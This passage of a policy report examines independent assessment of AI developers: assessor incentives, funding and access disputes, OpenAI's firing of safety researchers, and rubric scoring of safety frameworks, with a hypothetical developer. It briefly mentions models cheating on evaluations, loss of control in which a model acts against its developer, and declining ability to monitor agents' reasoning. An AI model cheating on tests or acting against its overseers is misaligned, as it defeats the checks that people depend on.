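| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Nothing | Developer's choice | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
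| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from January 2028 | Compliance with the act | An independent third party | $3 million per violation |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed September 2026 | Left to future standards | Registered auditors | No duty to hire an auditor |
| EU code of practice | Published July 2025 | The model itself, with two exceptions | Qualified independent evaluators | Under the AI Act, 3% of turnover or €15 million |
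| White House accord | Signed September 2026 | Whether internal controls work | Not defined | None |

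## Appointing, paying and supervising the assessor

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor, but each developer will choose and pay its own. An assessor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks for leniency. The terms of the appointment determine how strong that reason is.

### Selection by the company

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a committee of independent directors, not the executives, must appoint an American public company's auditor, set the fee and oversee the work. An AI developer could give a safety committee of its board the same responsibilities for its assessor, which would take the choice away from the managers whose decisions are under review. But the directors would still serve the company, while most of the people a dangerous model could hurt have no connection with the company.

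The weakest arrangement is for the company's own employees to act as assessors. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegated much of the work of certifying the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees, who acted on its behalf while Boeing selected, managed and paid them. Two of the airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software known as MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor.

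The House Transportation Committee's 2020 report on the crashes describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake. He judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Several Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about the session, but none told the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

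Delegation was only one of the causes. Boeing's design was poor, and FAA officials didn't fully understand how powerful the software had become, so they couldn't tell which parts of the work not to delegate. American regulators had delegated certification for decades while flying became much safer. But an employee who acts for a regulator needs protection from the employer, and Congress strengthened that protection in December 2020.

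### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to appoint and pay assessors comes from factories in Gujarat, India, some of which had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment, published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

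The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to the new arrangement. The other plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. Under the new arrangement:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Engineers returned to some plants to repeat the auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

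Under the old arrangement, many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied. Auditors who worked under both arrangements at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference can't be due only to honest people joining the scheme.

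Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the usual differences between plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. Honest audits might have achieved less without a regulator willing to act on them.

The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Pollution is also easier to check than an AI evaluation. An engineer who measures the same chimney a few weeks later should get a similar result unless the plant has changed, but two competent teams could get quite different results from the same AI model by using different prompts.

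Random assignment is harder when there are few assessors. Suppose four teams in the world can properly test Larkfield's model on biology. One of them designed Larkfield's own evaluation and another does paid consulting for the company, which leaves two without a conflict of interest. Choosing between those two at random would still prevent Larkfield from picking the more lenient one, but the selected team might be busy for months.

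The other changes need fewer assessors. Developers could pay into a central pool even if only one team were qualified to do the work. A re-check needs a second team, but only for a few selected tests, and a government institute could provide that team. Larkfield could therefore keep its chosen assessor at first and have an outside body pick the second team and the tests to repeat.

### Credit ratings before 2008

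Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Investors originally paid for these ratings, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the debt instead, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P while only Moody's was charging issuers, and the gap disappeared once S&P charged them too.

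The incentive became stronger when banks began packaging thousands of mortgages into securities. A few banks supplied most of this business, and they could ask several agencies for a preliminary view before paying for a rating. The policy analyst Keller Scholl writes in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that a bank that couldn't get the top rating, AAA, from one agency would go to a more compliant competitor. A US Senate investigation published a 2004 S&P email about adjusting its rating criteria because of the threat of losing deals. By the time the official inquiry into the crisis reported in 2011, 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's had rated AAA in 2006 had been downgraded.

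More competition can make this worse. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share in corporate bond ratings, the two established agencies' ratings rose and became less useful for predicting defaults.

The rating agencies' errors were only partly due to leniency. The agencies also relied on models that underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide. And many investors needed AAA ratings to satisfy regulations, so they wanted the rating whether or not it was accurate. A law that rewards AI developers for obtaining a certificate could create similar demand.

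### How AI assessors are funded

Several of the best-known AI assessors avoid fees from the companies they examine. METR relies on independent donors and, according to its *Why donate?*, cannot accept donations from employees of the leading AI companies. It also refuses payment from developers, and did so for its investigation of OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that the nonprofit research lab is taking no payment for its six-week pilot at OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing. The research organisation Epoch AI is funded mostly by grants and donations but also receives some money from AI companies such as Google.

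Donations remove the pressure to win repeat business, but they probably can't pay for annual audits of every large developer. Donors also have opinions about AI, and an assessor may hesitate to disappoint them.

An assessor that might one day sell itself to a developer has a reason to please it, and a list of fees would not reveal this conflict. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four outside assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined.

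Even an unpaid assessor needs the developer's permission to see an unreleased model. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology capabilities, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra but received four, NPR reported. It had to narrow its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, says at least 20 business days are often necessary. Refusing payment did not give two other assessors, METR and Transluce, control over access either, so a central pool would work best if its administrators also negotiated time and access for all the assessors.

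### Skills

Larkfield could staff a procedural assessment with an accountant and a compliance specialist. They would trace each of the year's eight releases from the test log to the officer's signature, with an engineer on call to explain the logs. A large accounting firm could provide this team quickly.

Judging the substance of the biology evaluation requires people who can build and run model tests. An engineer would have to connect the model to suitable tools, work out why it failed a task, and notice if it had found a way to cheat. A biologist with laboratory experience would judge whether the tasks included the steps that stop amateurs, and a statistician would work out how many attempts the team needed. Accountants can't learn this work from a manual in a few weeks, but excellent model testers may have little experience of sampling records or noticing that somebody signed an approval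 after the event.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that assessors fill such gaps through subcontractors or consortia. This is sensible if one named person is responsible for the overall conclusion. Otherwise the accountants may assume that the biologist checked the evaluation when the biologist has seen only the questions.

Specialists also need enough time. The three researchers who investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack spent six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

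Many people qualified to assess AI developers have worked for one or would like to. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between companies and assessors. A long cooling-off period would exclude much of a small field, so for now it may be better for assessors to disclose past employment and not assess their former teams. Shares in a developer are easier to deal with, because an assessor can sell them.

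### Ending the contract

An American public company can dismiss a difficult auditor, but it must tell investors within four business days and disclose any disagreements about the accounts over roughly the past two years. The auditor then writes a public letter saying whether the company's description is right.

AI assessors could ask for the same terms in their contracts. If Larkfield dismissed its assessor after the model succeeded in 30% of attempts at the biology tasks, both sides would then have to explain why. The assessor should also be free to resign and give reasons. A single three-year term would give the assessor less incentive to please Larkfield, but the assessor would have to leave just as its knowledge of the company became useful.

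Short pilots leave the developer with more influence over the assessor. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their first project with a fuller one in early 2027, but they have not finalised the details. OpenAI could therefore narrow or cancel the second project if it dislikes the first report. It may not intend to do this, but Transluce has to write the report without knowing whether it does.

### Control of publication

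The assessor should control the conclusions, and the developer should have a chance to correct errors and protect real secrets. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but it needs a deadline, such as the 90 days that security researchers often give software companies. Without one, the developer could postpone an embarrassing finding indefinitely.

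OpenAI has agreed to different publication terms with two of its assessors. The table draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), on Apollo's terms as thezvi quotes them, and on Transluce's announcement.

| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months | Six weeks |
| Redactions OpenAI may request | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
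| Main extra restriction | What employees say in discussions needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | No published results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| What the assessor may tell the public | How redactions and refused confirmations limited its conclusions | What access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and the effect on its conclusions |

The ban on results about internal models is a serious restriction because a model can cause harm before release, as happened in the attack on Hugging Face. Transluce will at least give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can also take disputes to that committee.

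The right to describe an assessment's limits soon proved useful. In early December 2026, Alex Meinke of Apollo said publicly that OpenAI was not giving its assessors the access it had promised and had confined Apollo's work to part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said the assessors had access to OpenAI's largest training run, transcripts, monitoring systems and staff, and could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) notes that neither side publicly identified a request that OpenAI had refused. It is therefore hard to say who was right, but readers of Apollo's eventual report will know to look for what Apollo couldn't examine.

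In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The pilots fall well short of that. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Apollo needed OpenAI's involvement before talking in depth with employees not on an approved list. A critic added that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

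### The dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors often learn where to look from a developer's own staff, who may be less willing to help if they fear for their jobs. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni said he had also worked on it.

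In a post reproduced by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property. Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email, using access that she had once needed for work and had tried to have removed.

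OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its research leaders wrote that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers' public letter described, and that the company does not fire people for raising concerns. The full note appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI also told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once and their misconduct went beyond work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). METR declined to comment.

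The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. OpenAI has not described the breaches in detail, perhaps for legal or privacy reasons, and the researchers can't disprove an accusation they say nobody has explained to them. Developers need to control confidential information, or they will stop sharing it with outsiders. But employees who read both accounts could reasonably decide it is safer to avoid assessors.

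The three safety researchers fired by OpenAI asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, in a letter quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Written rules would protect both sides, especially if they included a confidential way to reach the assessor. The developer could also agree to give its board's safety committee the evidence before dismissing anyone who had been an assessor's main contact.

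### Licensed private verifiers

Some reformers want governments to license the assessors. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in a 2023 paper. A government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to buy the services of one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and one that failed to achieve the outcomes could lose its licence.

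Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit, has a similar plan for "independent verification organizations", the term California uses in SB 813. Developers would choose whether to take part, and those that were certified would gain some protection from lawsuits. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that the plan would separate technical findings from political decisions.

Scholl objects that verifiers would compete to be fast and cheap. Once a verifier met the government's minimum, stricter testing would only drive its clients to a competitor. He points out that the government also certified the credit rating agencies, and they still competed by being lenient. Penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened the agencies' survival, whereas an agency that stayed strict would have lost business immediately. Scholl also notes that Fathom's plan wouldn't let verifiers impose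 meaningful penalties on developers, a power Hadfield and Clark would give private regulators.

Supporters can reply that the licence is meant to prevent this, since a verifier that passed dangerous models would lose its whole business. But that depends on the government noticing bad work in time, which is difficult when the outcome to avoid is a rare catastrophe. Supporters also have a strong reply in that governments lack enough experts to do the work themselves.

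A licensing authority would therefore have to check the verifiers' work directly. It could also assign verifiers to developers at random, as in Gujarat. Scholl thinks this would remove the competition that is supposed to encourage better methods. The authority could make verifiers compete on accuracy by giving more assignments to those whose results held up when another team repeated their tests. The repeated tests would have to be hard to predict, and researchers would first need to agree on how much the results of two sound tests can differ.

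### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues want their PCAOB-style supervisor to be a nonprofit that can revoke auditors' accreditation. The government would give final approval to its standards. They also recommend accreditation with different tiers and specialties, so that a firm could qualify to check cybersecurity without expertise in virology.

If assessors supervised each other instead, they would have reasons to be lenient. American accounting firms reviewed one another before Congress created the PCAOB, and shortly after Enron's bankruptcy, Deloitte completed a review of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, and gave it a clean report. AI assessment has the same problem on a smaller scale, since many of the leading people know each other and have written papers together. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce contributed to the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, and the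 new body could supervise all three organisations.

The PCAOB's design offers some protection. Only two of its five board members may be accountants, and it is funded by a levy on public companies and brokers rather than by fees that audit firms could withhold. An AI supervisor could reserve most board seats for people from outside the assessment industry and charge developers a levy. It would still need technical staff who could repeat an evaluation, and would have to recruit them from the same small pool as the assessors and developers.

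Until such a body exists, funders could do a smaller version of its work by picking one in ten completed assessments at random and paying a second team to repeat the test that mattered most to the conclusion. For Larkfield, that would be the 20 biology attempts. The second team would need the original prompts, tools and scoring rules, so Larkfield would have to agree to the re-check in its first contract, before anyone knew the result.

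## Scoring a published framework against a rubric

Anyone can score a published framework without a contract or the developer's permission. The scorer compares the text with a rubric, a list of criteria that describes what earns each score. Scoring is a way to judge whether the framework contains the right promises, and it gives a later assessor a list of promises to check.

### Building and applying a rubric

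The scorer first chooses the criteria, which should come from outside the frameworks. If they only listed what developers already promise, an industry with poor practices would score well. Stelling and colleagues did their study at SaferAI, an organisation that rates developers' risk management. They took 65 criteria from a proposed AI standard based on practice in other hazardous industries. Three of the six researchers had helped write that standard, so they were partly measuring developers against their own view of good practice.

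Each criterion should be narrow enough that a reader can find the relevant passage in the framework, so "good testing" is too broad. One of SaferAI's criteria, for example, is whether a developer justifies its claim that testers will match the elicitation efforts of likely attackers.

The scorer then defines the score levels before reading any framework closely. SaferAI used seven levels from 0% to 100%. For the elicitation criterion, some of the levels might look like this:

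| Score | What Larkfield's framework might say about elicitation |
|---|---|
| 0% | Nothing |
| 25% | Testers will try to bring out the model's full abilities |
| 50% | Testers will use the prompts, tools and further training available to a realistic attacker |
| 75% | The same, with the time and computing power they will spend |
| 100% | The same, with evidence that a well-resourced attacker could not do much better |

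Larkfield promises only "a biology evaluation", so it would get 0%.

Weights come next. They can have surprising effects when a rubric has several layers, so it is worth working out each criterion's share of the total before scoring anything. SaferAI gave each of its four dimensions a quarter of the total, then divided each quarter into smaller shares. When its published weights are multiplied together, the elicitation criterion counts for 1.5% of the total and having an oversight body outside the board counts for 2.5%. Larkfield could therefore gain more points by setting up a trust like Anthropic's than by writing a perfect passage on elicitation.

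For each score, the scorer copies the passage that earned it and explains why the passage did not earn a higher score. A second reader should then score the same passage, preferably without seeing the first score. At SaferAI, one researcher scored three dimensions, another scored the fourth, and two more reviewed all the scores for consistency, continuing until few disagreements remained. But people tend to accept a reasonable score they have already seen, so this process doesn't show how often two readers working separately would agree. On a criterion worth 2.5% of the total, raising a score from 25% to 50% adds about 0.6 points to the overall score, which can change a close ranking.

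Finally, the scorer publishes the reasoning. SaferAI published a quotation, an explanation and a suggested improvement for each of its 780 scores, more than 100,000 words in all. This lets outsiders find mistakes. For example, the study's summary of Google DeepMind praises the company for naming three internal safety councils, but elsewhere the study records that DeepMind removed those names from its latest framework and lost points for it.

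### SaferAI's scores for twelve frameworks

SaferAI published the study in December 2025 and later revised it. It covers the twelve developers that had published frameworks after signing the Seoul commitments. It scores each framework on four dimensions: risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance.

| Developer | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
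| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
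| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best practice combined | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The last row shows what a framework would score if it matched the best one on every criterion. Anthropic's score of 34% means that its framework contains, after weighting, about a third of what SaferAI thinks a framework should contain, not that Anthropic has dealt with a third of the risk.

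These low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. Stelling and colleagues say they set it high deliberately, because regulators and investors may expect the same assurance from AI developers as from other hazardous industries. They also cite the 54% as evidence that developers could do much better now, since each promise behind it already appears in at least one company's framework. This is a fair answer, but companies can write promises more easily than they can keep them. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five that the study treats as leading in AI capabilities, and such companies may face less pressure to act on what they write.

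The gap between the median and the best practice is largest in governance. Banks and nuclear operators have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades, so AI developers could copy these arrangements. In risk analysis, even the combined best practice scores only 39%, perhaps because nobody has worked out good methods. No framework sets a clear numerical standard for safeguards against misuse, such as the share of attacks a filter must stop. Measures against loss of control, in which a model acts against its developer's wishes, have a median score of 6%.

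All twelve frameworks scored zero for a commitment to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. A developer can still grant this right by contract, as Anthropic has largely done with METR, but a score based on the framework alone would not reflect it.

The study covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the August 2025 version of xAI's framework and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic replaced version 2.2 in February 2026, so its score of 34% applies to a policy no longer in force.

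SaferAI also disclosed that it helped write G42's framework, which came third. G42 scored 90% for having a management risk committee, while no other developer scored above 25%. G42 may well have better governance on paper than its competitors, but a different team should have scored it. This conflict of interest has little effect on the other main results. Based on the published scores and weights, the combined best-practice score would fall by one or two points without G42.

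### How weights change the order

Meta finished just ahead of Google DeepMind when the four dimensions were weighted equally. One could reasonably argue that risk treatment should count for more, because safeguards are what prevent harm. The table shows the results with risk treatment weighted at 40% and the other three dimensions at 20% each.

| | Equal weights | Treatment at 40% |
|---|---|---|
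| Meta (23, 27, 20, 15) | 21.25 | 21.0 |
| Google DeepMind (22, 21, 27, 12) | 20.5 | 21.8 |

For Meta, the second figure is 0.2 × (23 + 27 + 15) + 0.4 × 20 = 21.0. For DeepMind, it is 0.2 × (22 + 21 + 12) + 0.4 × 27 = 21.8. These totals are calculated from SaferAI's rounded dimension scores, and the 40% weight is an example that does not come from the study. If the other three dimensions split the remaining weight equally, DeepMind scores higher than Meta once the weight on treatment exceeds about 32%.

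Equal weights are no more neutral than unequal ones, because they assume that describing governance well is worth exactly as much as describing safeguards well. SaferAI can defend equal weighting, since good safeguards do little against a risk that nobody has identified, but a one-point lead doesn't mean much.

Other comparisons hold under any weighting of the four dimensions. OpenAI scored higher than both Meta and DeepMind on all of them, so it ranks above both. A scorer could report these comparisons and treat companies as roughly tied when their order depends on the weights.

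### Why other ratings disagree

Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. The index has 37 indicators in six areas, and safety frameworks are only one of the areas. The experts also considered research papers, test results and companies' answers to a survey. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman, also covers much more than frameworks.

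Both put DeepMind ahead of Meta. The table includes the index's separate grades for safety frameworks. The December 2025 grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Rating | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI, frameworks only | 20% | 21% |
| AI Lab Watch, overall | 20% | 5% |
| AI Safety Index, overall, July 2026 | C | D+ |
| AI Safety Index, frameworks, December 2025 | C+ | D+ |
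| AI Safety Index, frameworks, July 2026 | C | C− |

Stelling and colleagues, who report the AI Lab Watch figures, explain the disagreement by noting that other ratings give credit for safety research and model cards, and they regard the ratings as complementary. Those criteria probably account for much of the difference in the overall scores, but they can't fully explain why the index also favoured DeepMind on frameworks alone.

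The choice of criteria must matter too. SaferAI gave Meta 41% and DeepMind 13% for modelling how harm could happen, largely because Meta's framework describes specific threat scenarios. It also gave Meta 75% and DeepMind 10% for describing the outcomes they want to prevent. The index has only four indicators for frameworks, so each expert's general impression probably affects the result more.

A company may receive a grade for "safety frameworks" without having published one. The Future of Life Institute gave a D− to both Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, neither of which has published a framework, and explains that their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation. SaferAI did not rate companies without a published framework.

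The index's method is also less transparent than SaferAI's. Each expert decides how much weight to give the evidence, and the institute publishes only the average grades. Keeping individual grades confidential may help experts to be frank about companies they deal with, but readers can't test the effect of different weights as they can with SaferAI's scores. However, the experts can consider a company's conduct, which SaferAI deliberately excludes.

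The index is also more recent, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. For example, SaferAI had found no mention of loss of control in Meta's framework, while the index refers to Meta's provisions on it, although the experts found the industry's efforts in this area inadequate. Anyone who cites a rating should therefore give its date and scope.

### Presence and quality

A more basic limit is that SaferAI gives developers credit for describing a process, however poor that process is. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could score well for committing to outside audits even if it picked auditors with too little expertise or independence.

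Larkfield would benefit from this because its 20% threshold for the biology evaluation is a definite number. No real framework scored above 25% for numerical capability thresholds, so Larkfield might outscore all of them on that criterion, even if 20% is far too high to catch a dangerous model. Anthropic's framework earned 75% for involving outside auditors, mainly because it promised a procedural review, though there is still no public sign of one.

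The researchers reply that judging quality would require internal documents and data on whether safeguards work. They accept that a company may do more than it publishes, but argue that their criteria cover things a developer ought to publish. They say that if detailed promises expose the company to legal liability, that is the accountability a framework is meant to provide. These are good reasons to score the text, but they don't justify treating the score as a measure of safety.

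Other researchers have designed a rubric that addresses quality directly. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, proposed seven criteria with 21 more specific indicators. All three work at GovAI. They sort the criteria into three groups:

- **Effectiveness:** whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it, and whether it allows for uncertainty.
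- **Adherence:** whether the commitments are feasible, whether the company is likely to comply, and whether the staff responsible have enough power and resources.
- **Assurance:** whether outsiders can understand the commitments, and whether third parties examine them.

Graders give each criterion a mark from A to F. To earn an A, a framework must fully satisfy the criterion, leave room for only marginal improvement, and show effort clearly proportionate to the stakes. A framework could follow every current best practice and still get a poor grade for effectiveness if those practices aren't enough to keep the risk acceptable.

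Asking how well a framework satisfies a criterion is better than asking whether a relevant passage exists, but it is much harder to answer consistently. A D means that a framework "partially satisfies" a criterion and an E that it "minimally satisfies" it, and two experts could easily disagree about which applies. Alaga and colleagues list this among the rubric's limitations, along with its lack of weights and of specific advice on what a framework should promise. They suggest collecting grades through a survey, ideally of more than 20 experts, or through a Delphi study, in which experts grade separately, discuss their reasons and then revise their grades. A Delphi study may produce better arguments, but participants may also shift their grades towards those of the most prominent expert.

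Their third option is an audit, in which graders see confidential documents and speak to key staff. Only an audit would let a grader find out whether Larkfield had any evidence for its 20% threshold. The rubric's designers proposed it but did not apply it, according to Stelling and colleagues, who therefore have no published rankings from it to compare with their own.

The two rubrics work well together because a scorer could use SaferAI's narrow criteria to find out what a framework contains, then ask several experts to grade whether the most important parts would work.

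### Discretionary wording

SaferAI scored firm commitments higher than phrases such as "may consider", which leave the decision to the company. Two developers changed their frameworks during the study, and the researchers recorded how the new wording lowered the developers' scores.

| Subject | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, contacting law enforcement | A commitment to notify "immediately" | "we may notify" |
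| Google DeepMind, revising a model's safety case | "will be updated" | "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind, threshold for speeding up AI research | Faster than in 2020–2024, with doubling as an example | Faster than "historical rates" |

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. Under DeepMind's earlier wording, an assessor could check whether the company had updated its safety case. The later wording allowed the company to leave the safety case unchanged and say that nobody had thought an update was necessary.

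New wording doesn't prove that practice got worse. A developer may have learned that its old commitment was a mistake, or may do the same work while promising less. Stelling and colleagues accept this and mainly criticise the lack of explanation. They contrast these changes with Anthropic's 2026 decision to drop its commitment to pause unilaterally, which the company explained publicly at length. Explaining a change helps readers judge it, but they may still dislike it. Experts on the Future of Life Institute's panel criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta for weakening or abandoning pledges to pause.

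Some frameworks also make commitments depend on what other companies do. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to consider lowering its safeguards if a competitor had developed equally dangerous capabilities without those safeguards. Anthropic said it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Meta's strictest threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. A reasonable argument for such clauses is that a careful company that stops alone may lose business to a careless one. But if every developer measures itself against the others, standards can fall across the industry without any company breaking its commitments.

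A rubric that penalises discretion takes points from a developer that honestly replaces "will" with "may", but not from one that leaves in a promise it doesn't intend to honour. Rigid rules can also distort a company's work, as Anthropic said its testing deadline had done. Stelling and colleagues respond that whether flexible wording is appropriate depends on the framework's purpose. It may suit a document meant to help a company learn, but it makes the document much less useful to outsiders who want to hold the company to account. They also gave some credit for third-party auditing, which can provide accountability without firm public promises.

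The second purpose deserves more weight now that state laws penalise developers for breaking their frameworks. A developer can often keep some flexibility without being vague. For example, Larkfield could promise to delay release at 20% unless its board's safety committee approves an exception and publishes the reasons within a week. An assessor could check that promise, and the company could still respond to something unexpected.

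### Writing for the rubric

Developers can also use a published rubric as a guide to what to write. SaferAI gives every company a suggested improvement for each criterion, so Larkfield could assign a policy writer to work through the list. Adding one sentence about matching a realistic attacker could raise its elicitation score from 0% to 50%, even if Larkfield changed none of its tests. By contrast, English hospitals that met waiting targets in ways that didn't help patients still had to change what they did.

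Stelling and colleagues recognise that public ratings may encourage promises made mainly for reputation. They think independent audits and legal penalties could bring practice closer to what companies write. This seems right, so a promise copied from another company isn't always empty. Once Larkfield publishes a specific commitment on elicitation, its staff can cite it when arguing about the schedule, and an assessor can check it.

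SaferAI plans to keep its method fixed so that scores remain comparable from year to year. This helps track progress but also gives developers more time to learn what earns points. A scorer could keep the main criteria fixed and ask experts each year to examine a few promises in depth, without announcing beforehand which ones.

Scorers could also list known broken promises beside each score. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, took account of system cards and research papers. It later limited itself to frameworks, partly because large companies publish more, which might have given them an unfair advantage. As a result, the study mentions that xAI released Grok 4 without the evaluation results it had promised, but does not count this in xAI's score. A separate list would show readers such cases without giving companies credit for publishing more documents.

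## Checking whether documented procedures were followed

A compliance review checks whether Larkfield's staff did what the company promised in its framework, whereas scoring the framework covers only the promises. The reviewer works much like a financial auditor testing controls, but has to start from the company's public promises, which are rarely precise enough to check against a log.

### Turning promises into testable statements

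Larkfield promises a biology evaluation "before each release". That could mean before any customer can use the model, before a few trusted testers try it, or before Larkfield's own staff start working with it. The assessor should agree on a meaning with the company and write it down before seeing any evidence, so that neither side can choose the reading that suits the result.

| Promise | Testable statement | Records to check |
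|---|---|---|
| A biology evaluation before each release | Staff ran every task on the final version of the model before any customer could use it | Evaluation log, store of model versions, deployment log |
| Stronger safeguards at 20% or more | If the model succeeded in at least 20% of attempts, the safeguards were on from the moment of release | Raw scores, history of safeguard settings |
| Sign-off by a named officer | The officer approved the release after receiving the final results and before customers got access | Approval system, emails, deployment log |

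In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Aidan Homewood and colleagues describe a simpler and a more demanding way to check whether a company followed its documented procedures. In the simpler one, the reviewer grades each promise as the company wrote it, which takes little work but leaves a lot to interpretation. In the more demanding one, the company breaks each promise into controls, and the reviewer tests a random selection of them. In their example, a company promises to keep a safety case accurate after release, and the controls include naming two staff members to monitor the safety case and holding a meeting about it after each release.

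The second method gives clearer results, but a company could pass every control even if its safety case was wrong, because the two monitors might never read it. The company, or a firm it hires, also normally writes the controls before the review. An assessor therefore has to check whether meeting the controls would fulfil the original promise. Otherwise, the review will only show that Larkfield followed its own checklist.

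### Tracing one release

The assessor can then follow a single release from start to finish, which auditors call a walkthrough. Suppose the assessor picks the fifth of Larkfield's eight releases. The approval form names the right officer, gives a score of 1 in 20, and is dated 4 June, but the records in the company's systems show a different history.

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June, 18:40 | The biology evaluation ends | Evaluation server |
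| 3 June, 11:05 | Engineers save a new version of the model after further training | Store of model versions |
| 5 June, 09:00 | Customers get access to the new version | Deployment log |
| 5 June, 16:30 | Somebody creates the approval form | Document system |

Larkfield evaluated one version of the model and released another. Somebody also wrote the approval form after the release and backdated it. The assessor could not have found either problem from the form alone, but did not need any knowledge of biology to find them.

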